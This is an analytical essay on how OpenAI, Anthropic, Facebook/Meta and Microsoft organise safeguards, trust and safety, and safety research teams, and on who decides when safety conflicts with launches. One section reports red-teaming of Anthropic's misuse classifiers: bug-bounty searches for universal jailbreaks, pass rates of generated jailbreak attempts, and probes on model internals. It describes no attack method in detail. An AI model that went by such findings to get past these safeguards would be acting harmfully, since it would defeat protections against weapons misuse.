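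OpenAI divides the work by function, and several of its teams cover all of the company's main products, so it does not quite fit TSPA's dispersed model. This structure lowers the risk that one product's staff won't hear about a ban issued on another product. The greater risk is delay between finding a problem and fixing it.

Advertised pay gives a rough idea of how the company values these jobs, but it cannot show whose objections carry more weight. The ranges reached $425,000 a year before equity for investigators and US-based Integrity engineers, $335,000 for the Product Policy post and $295,000 for the model policy post. The jobs differ in seniority and technical skill, and none of them heads a department, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured the pay of department heads at banks.

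### The executives above OpenAI's teams

The reporting line is clearest for Safety Systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) covers a July memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. The coverage does not identify Glaese's manager. Chen seems most likely, since he announced the change and the role includes research.

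According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said on 18 August that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The staff who assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon therefore sit on the research side, while the engineers who detect attempts to use it for that purpose sit in Applied AI Engineering.

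There is less evidence about who oversees the other five departments. Fidji Simo, the chief executive of applications, stepped down in July 2026 and became an adviser. Simo may have overseen Applied AI Engineering and, less certainly, Product Policy, but the advertisements do not confirm this or name a successor. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes the co-founder Greg Brockman as increasingly involved at every level of the company, but this does not establish that the Integrity team reports to Brockman.

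Axios also reported that the head of safety, the head of ethics and the chief futurist had recently left. These departures affect safeguards staff even when their department doesn't move. An analyst who had persuaded one executive that a type of abuse needed more engineers may have to persuade that executive's successor too. Ali and colleagues found that staff in such jobs depend heavily on relationships like this.

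### Anthropic's Safeguards organisation

When Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, it described a broader Safeguards organisation that builds deployment infrastructure, implements safety mechanisms and maintains the policies for users. Safeguards combines policy, enforcement, engineering, data science and threat intelligence. In the pathogen case, the investigator, the classifier engineer and the policy writer would all belong to this organisation. If they disagreed about what to fix first, they could probably take it to a shared manager well below the chief executive.

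Safeguards works for the research and product sides of Anthropic. According to the job posting *Product Manager, Safeguards*, online in January 2026, the team protects both new features that come out of research and new products. It covers Claude.ai as well as Anthropic's own service for developers and the outside cloud companies that offer Claude. The product manager decides what protections to build, develops ways to measure what they miss and explains the business and technical trade-offs. This broad scope should help prevent gaps between services, although one manager cannot guarantee that the protections work equally well on all of them.

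Anthropic filed the same advertisement under "Product Management, Support, & Operations", which makes it less clear that Safeguards is a single organisation. Perhaps Anthropic's product managers share a reporting line and one or more of them are assigned to Safeguards. In that case, someone outside Safeguards might set the pay and promotion of the person who decides which protections to build. Or the heading might just help applicants find product management jobs. The advertisement fits either explanation, and the difference matters a good deal for whether Safeguards controls its own priorities.

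The Safeguards Research Team began with ten named members, under Mrinank Sharma. It started after Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's research on misuse classifiers trained from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The team planned to study how well safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them, and to automate red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It also planned to develop monitoring for misuse by people and for misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

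Its members expected that working closely with the rest of Safeguards would let them learn quickly whether a technique worked on real traffic, gain experience putting safety techniques into the product, and help decide which threats to prepare for.

Anthropic did not say who Sharma reported to. The phrase "broader Safeguards organization" suggests that the research team was part of Safeguards, but the team also promised to work "in close collaboration" with that organisation, a phrase people more often use for a neighbouring department. The announcement appeared on the blog of Anthropic's alignment researchers, so the team may have belonged to research. The announcement is from 2025, and the team's leader or reporting line may have changed since.

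Some of Anthropic's work to prevent misuse happens outside Safeguards. Alignment training belongs to a different team, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, separates some decisions about how the model behaves from the rules for its users.

Neither the announcement nor the January advertisement names the head of Safeguards or the executive that person reports to. The Information, a technology news site, sells access to an org chart of 64 influential people at Anthropic, last updated on 12 November 2025. Anthropic then had more than 2,000 employees, up from about 300 in December 2023. A company growing that fast adds layers of management and splits up teams, so a chart more than a year old is a poor guide to its structure in December 2026.

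The two companies do differ, but probably less than it appears, because the evidence for OpenAI is largely department labels and the evidence for Anthropic is largely the company's own description of a single organisation and its purpose. Safeguards could have internal divisions nearly as deep as those between OpenAI's departments, and staff in OpenAI's departments may work together every day. Still, Anthropic's classifier engineers and policy writers belong to a named organisation that exists to prevent misuse, while OpenAI's classifier engineers belong to one that also builds and launches products, so a dispute over priorities is likely to be escalated differently at each company.

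### How far to trust the evidence

Job advertisements are the best regularly available source on which department employs which staff. Companies write the advertisements themselves, usually recently, and have little reason to mislead applicants who will soon discover the truth. But staff often reuse old text, and department names change.

One OpenAI job shows both problems. An older copy of the advertisement for a protection scientist in London, on another investor's job board, listed the department as Intelligence & Investigations. By September 2026, the version for San Francisco and New York listed the department as Applied AI Engineering, but OpenAI still described the post as "within Integrity and Investigations". The London version of 3 December was completely rewritten and listed the job under Integrity.

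The simplest explanation is that OpenAI moved its detection engineers from the investigators' department to the product engineers' department and took some time to update the job advertisement. If so, the engineers gained closer contact with the people who build the products but no longer shared a manager with the people who find new abuse. Alternatively, only the label may have changed, or OpenAI may always have recruited for two similar teams under one title. The three versions of the advertisement are not enough to show which explanation is right, but someone who had read only the oldest would have been wrong about where OpenAI's classifier work sat in December 2026.

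Job titles can mislead too. OpenAI's engineering team, account operations team and content analysts all have "integrity" in their names, but they have worked in different departments. OpenAI also advertised for a Head of Trust & Safety Affairs in Global Affairs, the department that deals with governments and other outside groups. The job involved shaping the company's public account of its safety work, although the title suggests being in charge of enforcement.

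The partner teams listed in job advertisements help show the boundaries between teams. A 2025 OpenAI advertisement for a cyber policy specialist listed "investigative, integrity, safety, and ops teams" as partners, which suggests that OpenAI already ran those teams separately from Product Policy. But these lists are not precise. The list for the technical abuse investigator includes "investigations", which is the investigator's own department.

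Leaked memos can name the executive above a team, which job advertisements almost never do. Chen's July memo is the only source for Glaese's position above the safety teams. The Next Web and Gizmodo, both technology news sites, covered the memo, but both relied on a report in Wired, so their agreement adds little evidence. A memo also records only what a leader announced on one day, and the structure may change again before another memo leaks. In August, Axios was still describing the reorganisation of OpenAI's alignment teams as under way.

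Reports based on unnamed insiders need more care, particularly when they use words like "disbanded". In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and had given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web repeated the report and added that the teams that shipped the product now did this work. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. The Next Web published the denial and acknowledged that it should have asked the company for comment first.

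The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on biological and cyber risks. According to The Next Web, Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, remained at the company to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts disagree over whether the result still counts as a team, and the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI's statement is the better evidence on the reporting line because it names the manager, while The Next Web had no named source for placing the work in product teams. A company under criticism will choose its words to make a change look small, but its own staff could easily expose a false claim about who manages whom.

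Staff profiles are useful for finding names but less reliable for dates. *William McCants*, a profile on The Org, a website that collects company org charts, lists McCants as OpenAI's head of Intelligence and Investigations since December 2023, after six years at Google that included running intelligence for its trust and safety group. The profile is undated and may be out of date, since people often leave old jobs on such pages for months. It also omits McCants's manager, the most important fact for establishing a reporting line.

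Companies take the most care over their formal safety documents, but these reveal the least about org charts. A frontier safety framework is a company's published procedure for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. It may name the people or committees involved in approving a release, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards, and it describes the protections in place on a particular date. Regulators and journalists can hold a company to both, but these documents cover decision rights and safeguards rather than reporting lines. An engineer could build a classifier described in a system card, under a process set out in a framework, and report to a product executive whom neither document mentions.

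## Teams under product leadership

Suppose a product group plans to launch a feature in ten weeks that lets its chatbot read web pages. A safeguards engineer in the group attends the planning meetings and notices in the first week that users could get a forbidden request past the misuse classifier, which reads only what they type, by putting the request on a web page and asking the chatbot to follow it. The product's engineers can then send the page's text to the classifier and keep a record for investigators. If the safeguards engineer worked outside the group and heard about the feature in week nine, the group would have to rebuild part of it or postpone the launch.

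But the head of the product group sets the engineer's goals, and the company judges that person on growth, revenue and meeting launch dates. If the improved classifier still doesn't work in week ten, the product head decides whether to delay the launch and has the most to lose from a delay. The product head may also have given the engineer other work for much of the ten weeks.

Several people who run trust and safety teams warned the executive search firm Spencer Stuart about placing the work within product, where colleagues focused on growth may unfairly see it as an obstacle (*Advice for Building a World-Class Trust and Safety Function*, 2024). Product is still one of the three most common places for trust and safety, along with legal and operations. Spencer Stuart thinks any of them can work if the team's leader has enough authority.

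### Facebook's case for integration

Facebook is the best-documented example of this placement. According to Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021), the company used to address safety too late in development and made improvements only in response to specific abuses. It then embedded safety and security teams in its product development teams and introduced an Integrity Review, in which staff from several departments meet before a product launches to assess how people might abuse it.

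Facebook cited Live Audio Rooms, a feature for group conversations, as one example of the benefits of this arrangement. Users who had broken Facebook's rules too many times could not open a room or speak in one, and hosts could silence or remove speakers. Blocking rule-breakers requires the feature to check a user's record when they try to speak, and this check is much easier to add while engineers are still building the feature.

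Facebook also said it had invested more than $13 billion in safety and security between 2016 and 2021, and that 40,000 people worked on them. These totals don't show how many of those people could change a product, or who made the decision when safety and growth conflicted.

Meta (2023), formerly Facebook, told US senators in written answers that the staff who develop its apps had goals for safety and security as well as engagement, and that managers considered all of these goals together when giving the ratings that determine pay. It said it would not consider an organisation successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. When the senators asked who resolved conflicts between the company's main goals and its integrity metrics, Meta did not name anyone and replied that it set goals "with the goal of building the best app over the long term".

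One of the safety goals was to reduce prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. For hate speech, it was about 0.02% in the third quarter of 2022. A measured goal like this partly addresses Holmstrom and Milgrom's worry that staff neglect whatever their employer can't measure. But prevalence covers only what the rules forbid, and a global average can stay low while one country gets much worse. When asked for more detailed figures, Meta said they would often be less accurate.

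### Safety changes that cost engagement

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. Michigan Public's *The Facebook Papers* (2021) describes rank-and-file employees warning their leaders about the company's effects on society and politics. The documents contain detailed accounts of some individual decisions, including one about reshared posts. They are not a fair sample of the company's decisions, because Haugen had become a critic of the company and chose what to copy.

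From 2018, Facebook ranked posts partly by "meaningful social interactions", a score based on the comments, reactions and shares it expected a post to attract. One part of the score, the downstream model, predicted how much activity a post would cause after people shared it. Integrity staff found that removing this part reduced the spread of misinformation and inflammatory posts.

Facebook did remove it for posts about civic matters and health. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, confirmed in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that the company began phasing out such models for political and social topics in late 2019 and had not brought them back.

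Staff then proposed removing the downstream model for every post, because the classifier for civic posts missed many of them in countries at high risk of violence. They also proposed showing people fewer reshares of reshares. They planned to measure the effects on misinformation, inflammatory content, and growth metrics such as MSI.

The broader change went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in April 2020. According to an internal memo that the Wall Street Journal reported the next year, he was willing to test it but not to apply it broadly, and would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

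The company adopted the integrity staff's change for a limited set of posts but not for all of them. This is a better record than the common picture of a company that ignored its safety staff, since they found the cause of a problem and measured a fix that the company partly adopted. But under Zuckerberg's condition, a safety change that noticeably reduced engagement would fail however much harm it prevented.

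The chief executive made the decision, so a safety organisation outside the product groups would have had to take the same proposal to the same person. A different reporting line therefore might not have changed the outcome in this case.

Meta's answers to the Senate include a counterexample. The 2018 ranking change reduced time spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. Meta's leaders were evidently willing to give up some engagement for a change they believed in. But the change also made MSI more important, and two years later MSI was the growth metric that integrity staff had to avoid reducing.

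Political pressure can also lead executives to reject a proposal. Beecham and Carter (2021), of the progressive watchdog Media Matters, cite a Washington Post report about researchers who wanted Facebook's software to remove more of the hateful content aimed at vulnerable groups. Executives largely rejected the proposal, partly because they feared a backlash from "conservative partners". A team that reported to a policy executive might have felt that pressure more strongly.

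### The end of Civic Integrity

Civic Integrity worked on elections, posts by politicians such as Donald Trump, and Facebook's influence in politically fragile countries such as Myanmar. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up the team. According to The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* (2020), the team's roughly 300 members learned from internal memos that they would join teams in Central Integrity, a larger organisation under Rosen. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Civic Integrity, was on leave and expected to look for a new role.

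After Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, critics argued that Facebook had relaxed too soon. "We didn't dissolve that team," Monika Bickert, the company's vice president of content policy, said in a CNN interview transcribed by Media Matters. She said that the team, Civic Integrity, had become part of a bigger one.

Rosen defends what Facebook did during those weeks. The company had prepared emergency controls that it called "break the glass" measures. One of them lowered the confidence its classifier needed to remove a post automatically, before any person had reviewed it. Rosen says the company turned some measures off gradually as warning signs, such as spikes in reported content, returned to normal, and kept many in place through the inauguration on 20 January. Rosen calls it absurd to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one part of a much longer list of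 precautions.

Facebook could change its ranking and enforcement within days, so the emergency measures are good evidence for placing safeguards engineers close to the product. But they are weaker evidence about who should decide when an emergency is over. Rosen does not say when each measure ended, so outsiders cannot compare those dates with the spread of calls for violence. No one can know whether an intact Civic Integrity team would have kept more of the measures.

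The later effect on staffing is easier to see. During the 2020 campaign, Zuckerberg met regularly with an election team of more than 300 people from across the company. Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* reports that the company had dispersed this team by the 2022 midterms. About 60 people still worked mainly on elections, while others divided their time. The two groups of 300 may not have been the same people. Bickert could be right about the bigger team even if elections received less attention, because a manager responsible for many kinds of abuse can move engineers to whichever seems most urgent.

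Facebook moved Civic Integrity, a specialised team, into a central safety organisation rather than closer to the product, and the team lost a leader whose main job was civic integrity.

### Microsoft closes its ethics and society team

Meta and Microsoft each closed a small team of ethics specialists within about six months of each other, and both said people in product teams would carry on the work. Both teams had tried to anticipate harm before a launch, though neither was a full misuse safeguards team.

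Meta was the first to close such a team, shutting its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 amid a falling share price and cost-cutting (Taylor, 2022). The team had around 20 people, including engineers and ethicists, according to APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. A spokesman said most would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though Meta did not guarantee them jobs. He also said more people worked on responsible innovation within product teams than two years earlier.

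Microsoft's ethics and society team was on the product side, in the group that researches and builds the company's AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote company-wide rules and principles, and the ethics and society team helped designers apply them. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee recalled that people would read the principles and say they didn't know how these applied to their work.

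The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because "the pressures remain the same". He also said that the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into individual product teams. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023.

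The team's work on Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text, shows an advantage and a drawback of working near the product. Before launch, Microsoft's researchers found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in test countries anyway. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft chose a different fix.

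The researchers could test the tool early enough for Microsoft to change it, as supporters of this placement would hope. But Montgomery was under pressure to ship the models and also had the power to shrink the team that might delay them. The Office of Responsible AI, which sat outside the product group, survived the layoffs, but one case isn't enough to show that its position protected it. Microsoft may have valued company-wide rules more.

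Microsoft said in 2023 that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for responsible AI, both in its product teams and in the central office. In its first report on this work, in May 2024, Microsoft counted more than 400 people, over half of them full time. The headcount supports the claim that Microsoft did not abandon the work, but it cannot show whether specialists in a product team could still get a launch changed.

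### Meta automates its risk reviews

The main advantage of working close to the product is supposed to be early notice, which depends on leaders following the usual process. Zuckerberg loosened Meta's rules on speech in January 2025 after a small group had planned the change in about six weeks. Isaac, Frenkel and Conger reported that it blindsided even employees on the policy and integrity teams.

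Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments, according to internal documents described by Allyn and Bond (2025) in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Under the old system, a product team could not release an update until human assessors approved it, which gave the assessors something close to a launch veto. Under the new one, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team then verifies that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request this review.

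Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, said the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, while people still handled new and complex issues. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent content. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

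Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that the company could streamline its reviews but thought too much automation would make them worse. Krieger said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta mainly evaluates them on other things, including how quickly they launch. Some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. The questionnaire can also miss risks, because a team can't describe a way to abuse its feature that it hasn't thought of.

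Audits may not make up for this. If serious flaws are as rare among approved changes as policy violations are among conversations, random checks would miss most of them. Auditors would do better to check the riskiest changes, but then they need a good way to recognise risk, which is the problem the reviews were supposed to solve.

The old system also had drawbacks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could reduce duplicated work, though people still had to check them. If human reviewers spend most of their time on trivial updates, they have less time for the few that matter. The plan's safety therefore depends heavily on who decides which updates are serious, and Meta gave much of that decision to the teams that want to launch them.

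In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. Most of the employees had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". CPO Magazine reported that the cuts also affected people who worked on AI safety.

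Much larger cuts followed. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that executives had explored shrinking many teams by up to 60% and giving much of their work to AI. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 but dropped its plans for another round in November, after a staff revolt and disappointing results from AI.

InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, gives some of those results. Over a year, changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220%, new or updated features by 36%, and major technical incidents and possible data leaks by 40%. AI agents that write and change code seem to have caused some of these incidents, so the figures do not measure how well the automated risk reviews work. But they show that Meta had more features to review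 after it cut its reviewers.

Complaints about automation had spread to content moderation by November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which employees described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that wrongly removed posts because they missed nuance. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since a system can be better on average and still worse on unusual cases or in languages other than English. Neither account covers product launches, for which the most useful evidence would be the results of Meta's own audits, particularly how many harmful changes the software approved.

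### Which tasks gain and which lose

Safeguards engineers gain the most from sitting in the product group. To connect a classifier to a new feature, limit what repeat offenders can do or build emergency controls, they need to work in the product's code and get quick answers from product engineers. Product managers also have good reason to help them reduce wrongful blocks, which annoy customers.

When a safeguards team reports to product leadership, its pre-launch reviewers have more information but less independence, because they may have to tell the manager who sets their pay that the launch should wait. The team has the same conflict when it chooses the classifier threshold. It also has it when estimating how much abuse the classifier misses, because a careful estimate makes the group's own product look worse.

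Investigations and usage policy fare badly under product leadership because both need to cover all of the company's products, and the head of one product gets no credit for preventing abuse on another. Preparation for rare threats can also lose out to everyday work, since an engineer who prepares for an attack that never comes has little to show at a performance review.

A company could keep its safeguards engineers in the product group and have an executive outside it set their minimum requirements and protect their headcount. Spencer Stuart's interviewees favoured something close to this, with the heads of product and of trust and safety working as peers. But the outside executive would still need people in the product group who understood the requirements well enough to apply them. Microsoft closed the team that had shown designers how to use its AI principles, although it kept the office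 that wrote them.

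## Teams under research leadership

Before there were AI developers, internet companies had little reason to put safeguards staff under researchers. On a social network, users write the posts and the company decides which to show or remove. A chatbot writes its own replies, and researchers largely determine in training what it will write, so some of the protection against misuse has to be built into the model.

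Researchers control the training that teaches a model which requests to refuse. They can also read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, which may show that a request is harmful. They run many of the tests of what a model could help someone do, such as make a pathogen more dangerous. Safeguards engineers need the results well before launch to know what to build. A safeguards team outside research has to ask researchers for all of this, and they are usually busy with the next model.

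### What research can add to a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains from written rules, illustrate this dependence. The rules allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's researchers had Claude write many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, then trained one classifier to check what users type and another to check what the model writes. When the rules change, the researchers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

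Anthropic invited outsiders to test its first prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer every forbidden question in the test. In two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking and found none. But the prototype was not very practical because it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In a public test soon afterwards, however, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

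A 23.7% increase in compute is large for a company that is always short of chips, and a product manager could reasonably ask for a system that uses less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its researchers later reduced the increase to about 1%, and that the new system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use.

They did this mainly by adding a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. A flag from the probe only triggers this second check, so engineers can set the probe's threshold low without annoying users. In 198,000 attempts to defeat the newer system over more than 1,700 hours, testers found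 one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

On 10 million harmless requests a day, the first version of Anthropic's system would wrongly refuse about 38,000 more than an unprotected model, while the newer version would refuse about 5,000. A manager who only adjusts a classifier's threshold has to accept more wrongful blocks to catch more misuse. Anthropic's researchers reduced wrongful blocks and, by the company's account, also made the system harder to defeat. That improvement is a strong argument for keeping safeguards engineers close to research.

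The size of the improvement is less certain. The 0.38-point figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant. Anthropic also measured the two systems on different models. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold cut in computation, but its baseline is a more computationally demanding intermediate design, not the 2025 version.

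A probe needs access to the model's internals. One trained on an old model usually won't work on a new one, so someone has to train and test a new probe before each release. But researchers can give safeguards engineers early access to a new model without becoming their managers. Anthropic's researchers worked closely with its wider Safeguards organisation and may have belonged to it, so their success doesn't show that safeguards staff need to report to research leaders.

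Anthropic's research leaders also had their own reason to want the classifiers. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company could deploy models that offered significant help with biological or chemical weapons only if its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anyone who wanted to release a more capable model therefore needed a better classifier for those weapons.

### OpenAI replaces its trust and safety division

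OpenAI used to have a conventional trust and safety team. *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) describes the team's mandate as preventing OpenAI's models, and products built on them, from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. According to *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*, Techyes' copy of a report in The Verge, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took over the team while OpenAI looked for a successor with technical skills.

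By December OpenAI had apparently given up the search. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), also copied from The Verge, says the company was replacing the division with three teams. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning future AI systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models.

"Replacing" probably overstates the change, because two of the three teams already existed. OpenAI had announced Superalignment in July 2023, the month Willner left, and started Preparedness in October, according to Daily Maverick (2024). Neither was set up to deal with hate speech or online harassment. Safety Systems was the closest successor to the old division, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* gives user privacy and false information as examples of what the new team handled. Staff who handled everyday abuse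 had lost a leader whose main job was to oversee their work, much as Facebook's election specialists had three years earlier.

### From the chief executive to the research chief

Superalignment lasted less than a year, even though OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company moved the work into its research teams. Leike said that OpenAI had not devoted enough computing power to learning how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

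OpenAI closed two more teams over the next two years. AGI Readiness ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks.) The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. These teams dealt with long-term risks and did not run misuse safeguards, but they show that a specialised safety team at OpenAI may not last long.

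In March 2026 Altman told staff that he would no longer oversee the safety and security teams directly. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. Safety reportedly went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman. Those names come from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account on a little-known site, but Chen's actions in July are consistent with it.

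That month, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. In the memo, quoted by Maxwell Zeff in Wired, Chen explained that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner. In a statement, Chen said that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

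The head of Safety Systems probably moved further from the chief executive as a result. If Altman's "direct oversight" meant that Heidecke reported to him, and if Glaese reports to Chen, there are now two managers between that post and Altman, both research executives, where there were none before. A head of safety who disagrees with the researchers about a release would normally have to persuade these executives before reaching anyone with a wider view of the company.

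The merger mainly affected the people who decide how models should respond, build protections into them and test them for dangerous abilities. The memo is not known to have moved OpenAI's other safeguards departments.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July as part of a "streamlining process" before its stock market listing. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Engadget, which had repeated the report, corrected its article and apologised. The corrected version, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), says the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

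Even if OpenAI's account is right, the loss of a dedicated head could matter. Someone has to check that the research leaders for the different risks apply equally strict standards, and whether a model's moderate abilities in two areas become dangerous when a user combines them. Saachi Jain, their manager, can do that but also runs the rest of Safety Systems, while Scandinaro had fewer other duties.

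The Next Web also gave the case for dividing the work, which is that a central risk team can end up filing warnings and forgetting them, while a biologist who works beside the engineers can get a problem fixed. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber abilities, which shows that the company could still act on a warning after the change.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, includes a response from Achiam, who had left the company in July. Achiam accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they chose, but said nobody could judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved. OpenAI did not specify this in its public statement.

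David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned at about the same time. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's constant sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He said that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". The company replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

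### Earlier influence, less independence

Chen and Robinson agree that OpenAI was releasing models quickly. Chen wanted safety staff to join the work earlier so that they could keep up, while Robinson thought the company was moving too fast to be careful at all. If Robinson is right, a better place on the org chart won't help unless it also gives someone the power to slow the work down.

To illustrate Chen's reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a thorough set of tests for biological risk takes three weeks. A company that releases a model every six months can run the tests at the end and still have time to fix any problems. If it releases one every six weeks, the same tests take up half the time between releases. Safety staff would then do better to test early versions during training, when researchers can still change the training data or teach the model to refuse a new kind of request.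 A reviewer who sees only the finished model will mostly choose between adding a classifier, restricting who can use the model and asking for a delay.

Separate teams can also get on badly with the rest of the company. After OpenAI merged its Superalignment team into research in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". TSPA has a similar worry about central trust and safety teams.

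But critics of the July merger argued that a safety team in research has less power to delay a release, according to The Next Web. Research leaders probably hear less about wrongful blocks than product leaders do, and care less about this month's user numbers. However, they want to finish a model before their competitors, get credit for its abilities and keep enough computing power for the next one. Safety tests take time and computing power away from these goals.

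The conflict is greatest when a test could lead to expensive safeguards or a delay. Testers must decide how thoroughly to test a model before concluding that it can't help with a weapon. They might spend two more weeks testing, train a version that never refuses, or bring in outside biologists. An honest manager with a launch date in mind might reasonably decide that the testers had done enough. At OpenAI, Glaese manages both the testers and at least some of the researchers whose model they test. The company's Safety Advisory Group also reviews risks before launch, but it can only use the evidence that the testers give it.

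A merged structure also changes who hears about a disagreement. If the heads of research and safety both report to the chief executive, they can each present their case. If one executive manages both groups, that person may settle the dispute quickly, without anyone higher up hearing of it. This is an advantage for most questions, since a chief executive shouldn't have to decide which training data to leave out. But it could also keep the chief executive from learning that experts disagreed about a close decision to release a dangerous model.

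Superalignment's history suggests that independence alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. The team had its own name, a co-founder as one of its leaders and a public promise of a fifth of the company's computing power, but Leike still said it couldn't get what it needed. An executive like Glaese, who controls both research and safety, might find it easier to move chips and people to a neglected safety project. Whether that happens depends on how much Glaese wants it to and how Chen and Altman judge Glaese's performance.

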